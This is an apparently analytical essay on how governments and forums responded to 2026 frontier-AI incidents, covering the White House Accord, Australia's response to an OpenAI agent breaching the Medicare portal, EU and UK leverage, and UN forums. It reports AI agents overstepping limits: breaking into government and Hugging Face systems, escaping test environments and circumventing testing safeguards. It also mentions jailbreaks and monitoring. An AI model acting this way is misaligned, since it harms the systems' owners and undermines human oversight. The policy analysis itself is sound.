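The dispute also made the June order less voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for models, his Commerce Department imposed one on a single company under a different law. In the second half of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after the government asked it to. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen the Commerce Department impose a licensing requirement on a developer that had lost the government's trust.

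None of the foreigners affected took part in the talks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, pointed out that the pause had hit British customers as well as American ones, and raised the question of technological sovereignty (am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026)). Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when its international partners could regain access, although they had also been using the model to defend their systems.

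Anthropic concluded that governments and developers need agreed criteria for deciding when a jailbreak is serious. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same. The company also called for regulation that applies these rules equally to all frontier developers. It has an interest in that outcome because it had just been the only developer under such controls.

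### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its wording. Each company promised four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
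2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

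The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The first commitment applies to models in training, so it could cover a research prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The European Union's reporting duty does not cover such prototypes.

It is less clear whether the Accord would have prevented that intrusion. A second team might have overruled the OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the test in June, but that team would also have worked for OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. One company's auditor could spend a month trying to get agents out of a closed test environment while another company's auditor reviewed documents, and both companies could claim to have kept their promise.

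Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. The signatories wrote it as voluntary commitments with no penalty or enforcer, and no statute requires the companies to keep them. They left legislation for later, writing that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. The government might be able to use existing law against a company that publicly promised an audit and then misled people about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it is already investigating several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the FTC would have to show that the company deceived consumers, which is different from showing that its models were unsafe.

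Only one of the Accord's seven signatories is a state, so it is not multilateral in the sense that matters for shared risks. No other government helped write it or can invoke it. It is still more general than the Fable settlement, because all six companies accepted the same four commitments. This eases the free-rider problem that weakened the developers in their dealings with the Pentagon, because a company that pays for an auditor under the Accord knows that its main American rivals have promised to do the same.

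### Speed, and what it costs

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance argued on the day of the signing (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies signed the Accord within ten weeks of learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

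Developers also have technical knowledge that legislators lack. Anthropic, for example, could test several models against the Amazon report and train a new classifier in about two weeks. A law specifying which requests a model must block would be out of date within months, but a company and an expert agency can revise a safeguard whenever someone finds a way around it.

In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, including five of the Accord's six signatories. Those commitments already included testing by outside experts before release. They did not stop the agent incidents of 2026, although nobody can say how many other incidents they prevented. The next president could let the Accord lapse without asking Congress, and the companies could also drop it, especially if an expensive precaution let a competitor overtake them.

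Private talks between the government and the leading companies can also serve the companies' interests. Crowell & Moring warns that the companies' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the signatories agreed on a safeguard that only a very large company could afford, the requirement might make models safer and keep out new competitors.

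Other countries have no right to see the auditor's findings. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the four commitments do not include publishing the reports or giving them to any government. If an auditor found in 2027 that a developer's monitoring could not detect agents leaving a test environment, the board would know, and the White House might. An Indonesian hospital that those agents could reach would learn of the danger only if someone chose to tell it.

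### What Illinois adds by statute

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires safety audits for AI developers. It differs from the Accord because it is a statute.

| | White House Accord | Illinois's audit law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | Developers that meet the law's criteria, whether or not they agreed to it |
| If a company skips its audit | It may lose reputation and goodwill in Washington | It has broken the law |
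| Who decides what the duty means | Each company, unless the signatories agree on a standard | Ultimately the courts |
| How the terms can change | The signatories can revise or abandon them | The legislature has to amend the law, unless Congress or a court overrides it |

Under the Accord, a company with a worrying audit could delay fixing the problems until after a profitable launch, or change auditors, and face only criticism. Under an audit statute, a company answers to an official whose job is to enforce the law. The statute also protects a company that wants to be careful, because its competitors cannot save money by skipping the audit.

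The comparison doesn't settle which audit is better, because a company can voluntarily pay for a more demanding audit than a statute requires. California has tried to address audit quality by adopting laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. State laws are also vulnerable to federal action. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

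Foreigners have no vote in Illinois either, but developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so an improvement forced by an Illinois audit could also make the model safer in Jakarta or London. The Illinois law's text is public, so other legislatures can copy it. They could also copy the Accord's four layers, but they would have to add their own enforcement.

### From September to December

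Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. At its first meeting in mid-October, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)).

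Clayton soon went further than the Accord. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a State Department website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington will probably obey such an instruction, but a foreign ministry with the same problem would have less leverage over the company.

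On 3 December the force met the signatories and set dates for them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates, citing a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

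These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will take longer to learn what the auditor found. The force's report is due around 1 February, a day after the board committees are supposed to have met. So Clayton will have to advise Trump on whether voluntary controls are enough before most auditors have had time to test them.

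## Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom facing foreign developers

The Fable settlement and the Accord were agreements between the US government and companies under US law. Other governments must deal with the same companies from abroad. Australia confronted OpenAI after one of its agents broke into a government website. The European Union relies on a law backed by a large market. The United Kingdom offers developers a testing service they find useful.

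### The Medicare portal breach

The breach happened early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in San Francisco). OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

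The agent found that it could send instructions to the server through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed the files on the server and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency that day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

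TechRadar counts 84 days between the breach and the email. Nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days, and between OpenAI and Australia, only OpenAI knew about it for the other 30. A duty to report would shorten only the second period. Detecting the breach sooner would take better monitoring by OpenAI or by Services Australia, which had not detected the intruder.

The 30 days may have included a missed opportunity. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

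### What OpenAI admitted and promised

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). He said OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, 2026). An inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026).

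OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised a task force with independent Australian experts, and credits and technical help for defending the country's critical infrastructure. Australia had asked for Altman to appear at an inquiry, but OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

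Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October, after OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. He conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had not called ministers because they thought of the breach as a technical matter.

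Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This was probably the day's most important admission, because it meant Australia had depended on the company both to prevent the harm and to reveal it.

OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately in future, even with partial information, and to update them regularly. It is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this let the company warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, the week before the hearing.

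That is a large improvement on 84 days, but it is a single case, and the account comes from OpenAI. The two sides do not appear to have signed an agreement. OpenAI made unilateral pledges under political pressure and can change them.

By November the threat of legal consequences had faded. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. Albanese by then described its effect on personal privacy as minor.

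### If OpenAI had refused

If OpenAI had sent its email and then declined to apologise, testify or change anything, Australia would have found it difficult to prosecute the company. The basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data under Australia's Criminal Code requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agent to break into the portal, or to have known at the time that it had. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

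Parliament could not have forced Altman to come from California either. Australia's better threats were commercial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the country as a key location for AI data centres because of its land and renewable energy. OpenAI and Anthropic also want changes to copyright law, and told the committee that these would encourage them to invest in data centres and train models in Australia. The government could have delayed approvals, stopped buying OpenAI's products or refused to discuss copyright.

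These threats would also have hurt Australia. The government wants the investment, and its security agencies have argued that letting frontier developers train models locally would give it "access and influence" over leading systems. A company can build its data centre in another country, but Australia has few other frontier developers to choose from. The copyright threat was weaker still, because Canberra had already refused the exemptions the companies wanted, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* explains.

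The US government might also have objected. It had criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, and it could have treated a penalty against OpenAI as another attack on an American company.

The threat of publicity was probably Australia's strongest leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI depends on the trust of many governments and was already under investigation in Washington, so an open quarrel with a friendly country would have harmed it more than losing an Australian contract. But Australia could not have threatened to publicize the breach if OpenAI had stayed silent about it in August.

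### Making silence expensive

Albanese announced a planned AI safety regulator on 10 November, along with 18 recommendations from a government review. His government accepted all of them but did not publish the review itself. The new rules would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Developers would have to:

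- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- tell the government rapidly about incidents;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards change.

The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027 but has given no date for the duties to begin, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. Until the duties begin, a company that finds another breach can still decide whether to tell anyone.

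The review also asked departments to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the break-in. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work.

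Harsh penalties can discourage reporting, though. Suppose a breach carries a fine of A$10 million and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering one that the company hides. A company that stays silent faces an expected fine of A$1 million, while one that reports the breach pays the full A$10 million. To make reporting cheaper, the government would have to add a concealment penalty of more than A$90 million.

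The alternative is to stop the regulator from using a company's report against it. Australia already limits how its agencies can use some of what companies tell them about cyberattacks, and the review asked the government to explore similar protection for AI incidents. The parliamentary committee's final report made a more detailed proposal, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The proposal would still let regulators investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

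In the invented case, a company that reports would then face only the original 10% chance of a A$10 million fine. A company that hides the breach would face the same chance plus any penalty for concealment, so even a modest penalty makes reporting the better choice. This assumes the report doesn't lead investigators to evidence they would otherwise have missed, which may be hard to guarantee.

OpenAI and Anthropic said at the hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This was an easy position to take, since they had already promised to report and a law would put the same duty on their competitors. Agreement on independent testing may be harder to get. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Its 46 recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

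### One regulator for 27 countries

The European Union already has most of the powers that Australia is planning. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Only the Commission enforces these duties. A developer outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it.

The Commission can begin with a binding request for information. The request must state its purpose, the information required and the deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to answer or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a Europe-wide danger, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the customer interface or by other technical means,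 including the source code.

The European Commission can require a developer to comply with the EU AI Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

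A request for information is the easiest of these steps for the Commission to take, and it would have been useful to Australia. A government that suspects a breach can use one to make evasion punishable. But the Commission has to suspect something before it can ask, and nobody in the Australian government would have known to ask about the Medicare portal in August.

Before ordering a developer to act under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with it. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The agreement is still bilateral, but the developer can't quietly abandon it, as OpenAI could abandon its promises to Australia.

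A larger market makes such commitments easier to obtain. In another invented example, access to each of 27 countries is worth 1 a year to a developer, and a safety measure costs 4 a year however many countries require it. If one country threatens to exclude the developer unless it adopts the measure, the developer will leave, because leaving costs it only 1. If all 27 make the threat together, the developer's disagreement outcome worsens to a loss of 27, so it adopts the measure.

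Five of the countries could also succeed, since the developer would lose 5 without them. But the developer could offer one of the five a small favour to drop out, reducing the threat to 4. EU governments avoid this problem because none of them can bargain separately over the Act. They settled their differences when they negotiated the law, so the Commission can deal with each developer as a single party under common rules.

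A ban would also hurt European businesses that use American models, since losing one could put them at a disadvantage to competitors elsewhere. Developers have used this dependence before. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU because it found the regulation there too unpredictable. President Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Such threats leave the Commission worse off if negotiations fail, so it may gain more from threatening to restrict a model than from restricting it.

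The Act has no reporting duty for unreleased models. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on such a model, and if it had broken into a Portuguese health portal instead, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not require a report. Australia's plan is wider on this point because its security duties would cover every stage of development.

### Britain's testing agreements

The United Kingdom has neither a law like the AI Act nor a market as large as the EU's. Its main asset is the AI Security Institute, a research body in the government's technology department that tests frontier models, often before their release. No British law requires developers to hand over a model. Several developers promised access at the Bletchley summit of November 2023. In 2025, the government signed memoranda of understanding on voluntary cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI.

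Developers agree to the tests partly because they would rather learn of weaknesses before launch. The institute's researchers can attack a model's safeguards before criminals do, and they can consult government specialists on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, who know things a company cannot look up. In December 2025 the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested.

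Both sides gain from the arrangement, and neither has to threaten the other. It also gives Britain information early. British officials could learn about weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, for instance, before the public could use the model, whereas the Australian government learned about the OpenAI agent 84 days after it had broken in.

The institute shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them. It holds back details that could help attackers, reveal commercial secrets or let developers prepare for its tests. It does not certify models as safe and cannot stop a release.

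A developer can withdraw access whenever it likes. It could also hand over a model too late for thorough testing, or with restrictions that prevent the most revealing experiments. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given the UK AI Safety Institute access to models before release, months after their promises at Bletchley. Cooperation improved later, which suggests that developers came to value the tests. It could decline again if they hire enough specialists of their own or are rushing to beat a rival.

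This dependence may affect what the institute publishes. If the institute embarrassed a developer just before a launch, the developer might provide its next model a week late, or not at all. There is no clear evidence that the institute has softened a report for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble telling because they don't see what it leaves out. A legal right to test models would remove this worry, but it might also make developers less forthcoming, since they would be dealing with an inspector instead of a partner.

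The agreements also give Britain no say over what Washington does, as British users of Fable 5 found in June.

### How much reached other countries

| | Australia | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can offer | Data centre sites, possible copyright changes | Access to one large market under one set of rules | Expert testing before release |
| What it can threaten | Publicity now; penalties once it has a law | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model | Very little, beyond ending the service |
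| When it learns of a problem | When the developer decides to tell it | After an incident report, or when it asks | Often before release, if the developer gives access |
| What it lacks | A legal duty on developers to report | Reporting on models not yet on its market | A right to demand a model |

Australia got its promises only after the breach, because they resulted from publicity that depended on OpenAI's disclosure. The European Union can act earlier and punish a refusal, but it still has to know where to look. Britain has the least legal power of the three but may often know the most, because its technical skill gives it access to developers' systems when faults are cheapest to fix.

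A country can copy only part of this. Kenya could hire good testers, but a developer has little reason to work with dozens of separate institutes before every launch. Kenya could also pass its own copy of the AI Act, but a developer would lose much less by leaving Kenya than by leaving Europe.

Some of OpenAI's concessions to Australia should also help other countries. Its promises to monitor tests in real time and notify victims at once were not limited to Australia, and by the hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia was only partly responsible for this, because OpenAI had started reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. The new task force and the help with cyber defence, however, are for Australia alone. The planned law would require companies to notify only the Australian government, so OpenAI could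 still choose whether to notify a Kenyan ministry whose website the same agent had entered.

European enforcement, like an Illinois audit, could also protect people elsewhere if the developer sells the improved model everywhere. But a market restriction removes a dangerous model only from Europe and leaves it on sale in Australia or Kenya, where the developer may push harder for customers to make up for the lost sales. Incident reports don't automatically reach other governments, because the Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information.

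British testing probably has the widest effect for its cost. When a developer fixes a weakness before release, every user of the model benefits, including users in countries that have no dealings with the institute. But if the developer decides not to fix it, the institute may not publish what it found, and other governments would have to find the danger themselves.

Closer cooperation among testing bodies could reduce that problem. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Marles's argument that independent experts should test new models, a job that would fall to Australia's AI Safety Institute. The parliamentary committee suggested that developers training models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the international network of such institutes. An Australian regulator might then accept a British evaluation of a Californian model,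 sparing the developer a second round of tests. Australia would gain legal backing for testing, a skill it is still building, and developers that refused Britain's tests would face a penalty that Britain itself cannot impose. The developer would still have to let Britain share the results.

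## The many-state forums of 2026

A country like Kenya has little leverage over a frontier developer on its own, so it can influence AI rules mainly by joining with other countries. Six groupings mattered most in 2026, leaving aside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | What its reports conclude from the evidence |
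| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing binding; its co-chairs write a summary |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Measures that bind every UN member |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission | Nothing; it is an appeal to companies and governments |
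| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | 38 states that have signed its founding treaty | Its own cooperation programmes, once it operates |
| Pax Silica, led by the United States | 25 signatories | Joint projects on supply chains, under a non-binding declaration |

### The UN's scientists and its yearly dialogue

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel assesses the evidence on AI, and governments discuss it in the Dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes that the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses.

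Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. When Guterres presented their first report on 1 July, he called the Panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The report is a preliminary assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its subjects range from the economy and security to human rights, child safety and the reliability of AI systems (UN News, 2026). According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs want the report to be a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI.

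The best-known model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI panel's experts instead write their own conclusions. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes their mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Governments cannot remove findings they dislike, but they have not endorsed the findings either.

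The Panel can also publish shorter papers between its annual reports. On 21 September, ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, it released the first of these, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. The Panel relies on their voluntary cooperation because it cannot require anyone to hand over a model or an incident log.

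The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ending the day before OpenAI's agents began reaching the public internet. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

The two co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

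- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the United Nations offers a place for all of them to meet.

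None of these points is about containing dangerous tests or reporting incidents. Most of the countries in Geneva use AI that foreign companies develop, and a government with few data centres worries more immediately about missing out on the technology than about an escaped agent. A forum that represents such governments fairly will spend much of its two days a year on access, which leaves little time for other subjects.

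The fourth point also shows how little the summary commits anyone. The co-chairs wrote the summary without needing states' approval, so it could report growing agreement on international cooperation in the same month that the United States told the Security Council it rejected global governance of AI.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), they have a harder job than their predecessors because governments expect them to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

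### The Security Council session

The Security Council is the only one of the six that could impose duties on every country. It did so in 2004 with resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution could require every government to make its developers contain dangerous tests and report escapes. It would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain.

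On 23 September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", The Irish Times reports. He had taken the same position before the summer's incidents, saying in February that the United States "totally rejects" global governance of AI (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).

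He said America's elected representatives would regulate on behalf of Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. This is a serious point, because voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly but have no such power over an international regulator. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes his list of what Washington had already done, including testing new models with their developers.

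The argument's weakness is that an AI incident can affect a country whose voters have no say over the developer responsible. Australia is following Kratsios's advice by writing its own law, but it can regulate OpenAI only because OpenAI wants to do business there. A developer with no customers or data centres in Australia could ignore the law and still cause the next breach.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, took the opposite position in the same meeting, calling for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". But a consensus rule would give China a veto over the framework's decisions. In July Beijing had also submitted a paper to a UN meeting on digital security. The paper, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), argues that all countries have the right to choose their own path in developing the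 technology, and its guiding principle is "digital sovereignty".

Neither China nor the United States is offering to let an outside body overrule it, but they differ over whether to negotiate common rules at the United Nations. This matters to other countries because China would probably join talks on a UN text and try to weaken it, while the United States may not take part.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council that no single nation or actor should dominate AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. Six days later, both companies signed the White House Accord, which no other government has joined.

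### The call for control of frontier models

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal of about 300 words at the UN's headquarters. It responds to AI systems that, in its words, have been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

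1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
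3. UN members should look into setting up an international institution. It would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, India, Britain and France did not sign. Other leaders can still add their names.

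The demand for mandatory testing has two gaps. It is addressed to companies, which can promise to test their own models, but only a law can make testing compulsory for their competitors. It also covers testing before deployment, but OpenAI never meant to deploy the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A company could comply fully and still lose control of its agents during the tests.

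The request for shared incident reports is more promising, because the signatories could act on it without the United States or China. If OpenAI told Australia that an agent had entered an Australian ministry's systems, and Australia had agreed to pass such reports on, Kenya could check its own systems for the same flaw the next morning. This would take little work, since each government would only forward what it already knew. There appears to be no public sign that the signatories have set up such an arrangement.

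The proposed institution is the most ambitious and least developed part. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Eisenhower proposed that agency in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined the talks on its statute. An AI agency without the United States and China could set standards, but it would have no right to inspect the laboratories that produce most frontier models.

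Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the capability thresholds are also undefined. If the threshold were, say, the ability to break into a well-defended network without help, someone would have to test for it, and the developer would have to allow the test. Once the institution had convened its members, they would need to know what they could ask the developer's government to do. The Call leaves all of this for later negotiation.

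### Singapore's suggestion

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested one way to conduct that negotiation. He told the General Assembly on 27 September that governments should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the UN's approach to climate change.

A framework convention lets states agree on a problem before they agree on a solution. They first sign a treaty that sets out general aims, establishes regular meetings and requires members to report information. They add specific duties later in separate protocols, which each state can accept or refuse. In the ozone treaties, for example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the process it created led two years later to the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. For AI, the first treaty might require states to exchange incident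 reports, and a later protocol could specify how developers must contain their tests.

The General Assembly can start such talks by majority vote, so the United States could not veto them as it could a Security Council resolution. In 2024, for example, the Assembly voted to begin work on a framework convention on international tax cooperation. The American delegation walked out in February 2025, and the other delegations continued without it.

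The climate precedent is less encouraging. Members of the climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they take most decisions by consensus. Its first protocol left the two largest emitters without binding targets. An AI convention could likewise impose detailed duties on countries such as Norway and Kenya but none on the countries where most frontier developers work. Singapore has only suggested the idea, and no government appears to have proposed a text.

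### The Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica

China and the United States have been building groups of their own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among them, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) adds Brazil. None of the 29 was a G7 or EU country, according to *Waico*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. Nine more countries had signed by mid-August.

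The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". In practice, the organisation will mostly promote the use of AI. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian summary, lists technology exchanges, coordination of national strategies, joint research and help with using AI in industry and medicine. Neither summary mentions testing models, inspecting developers or warning members of an incident.

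WAICO is a treaty organisation, so countries that sign the agreement must then approve it. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that China was the first of the 38 signatories to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, which keeps the official record of who has joined (Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Klerk reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but that may be only the date of the Russian decree. There is no public sign that the organisation has begun work.

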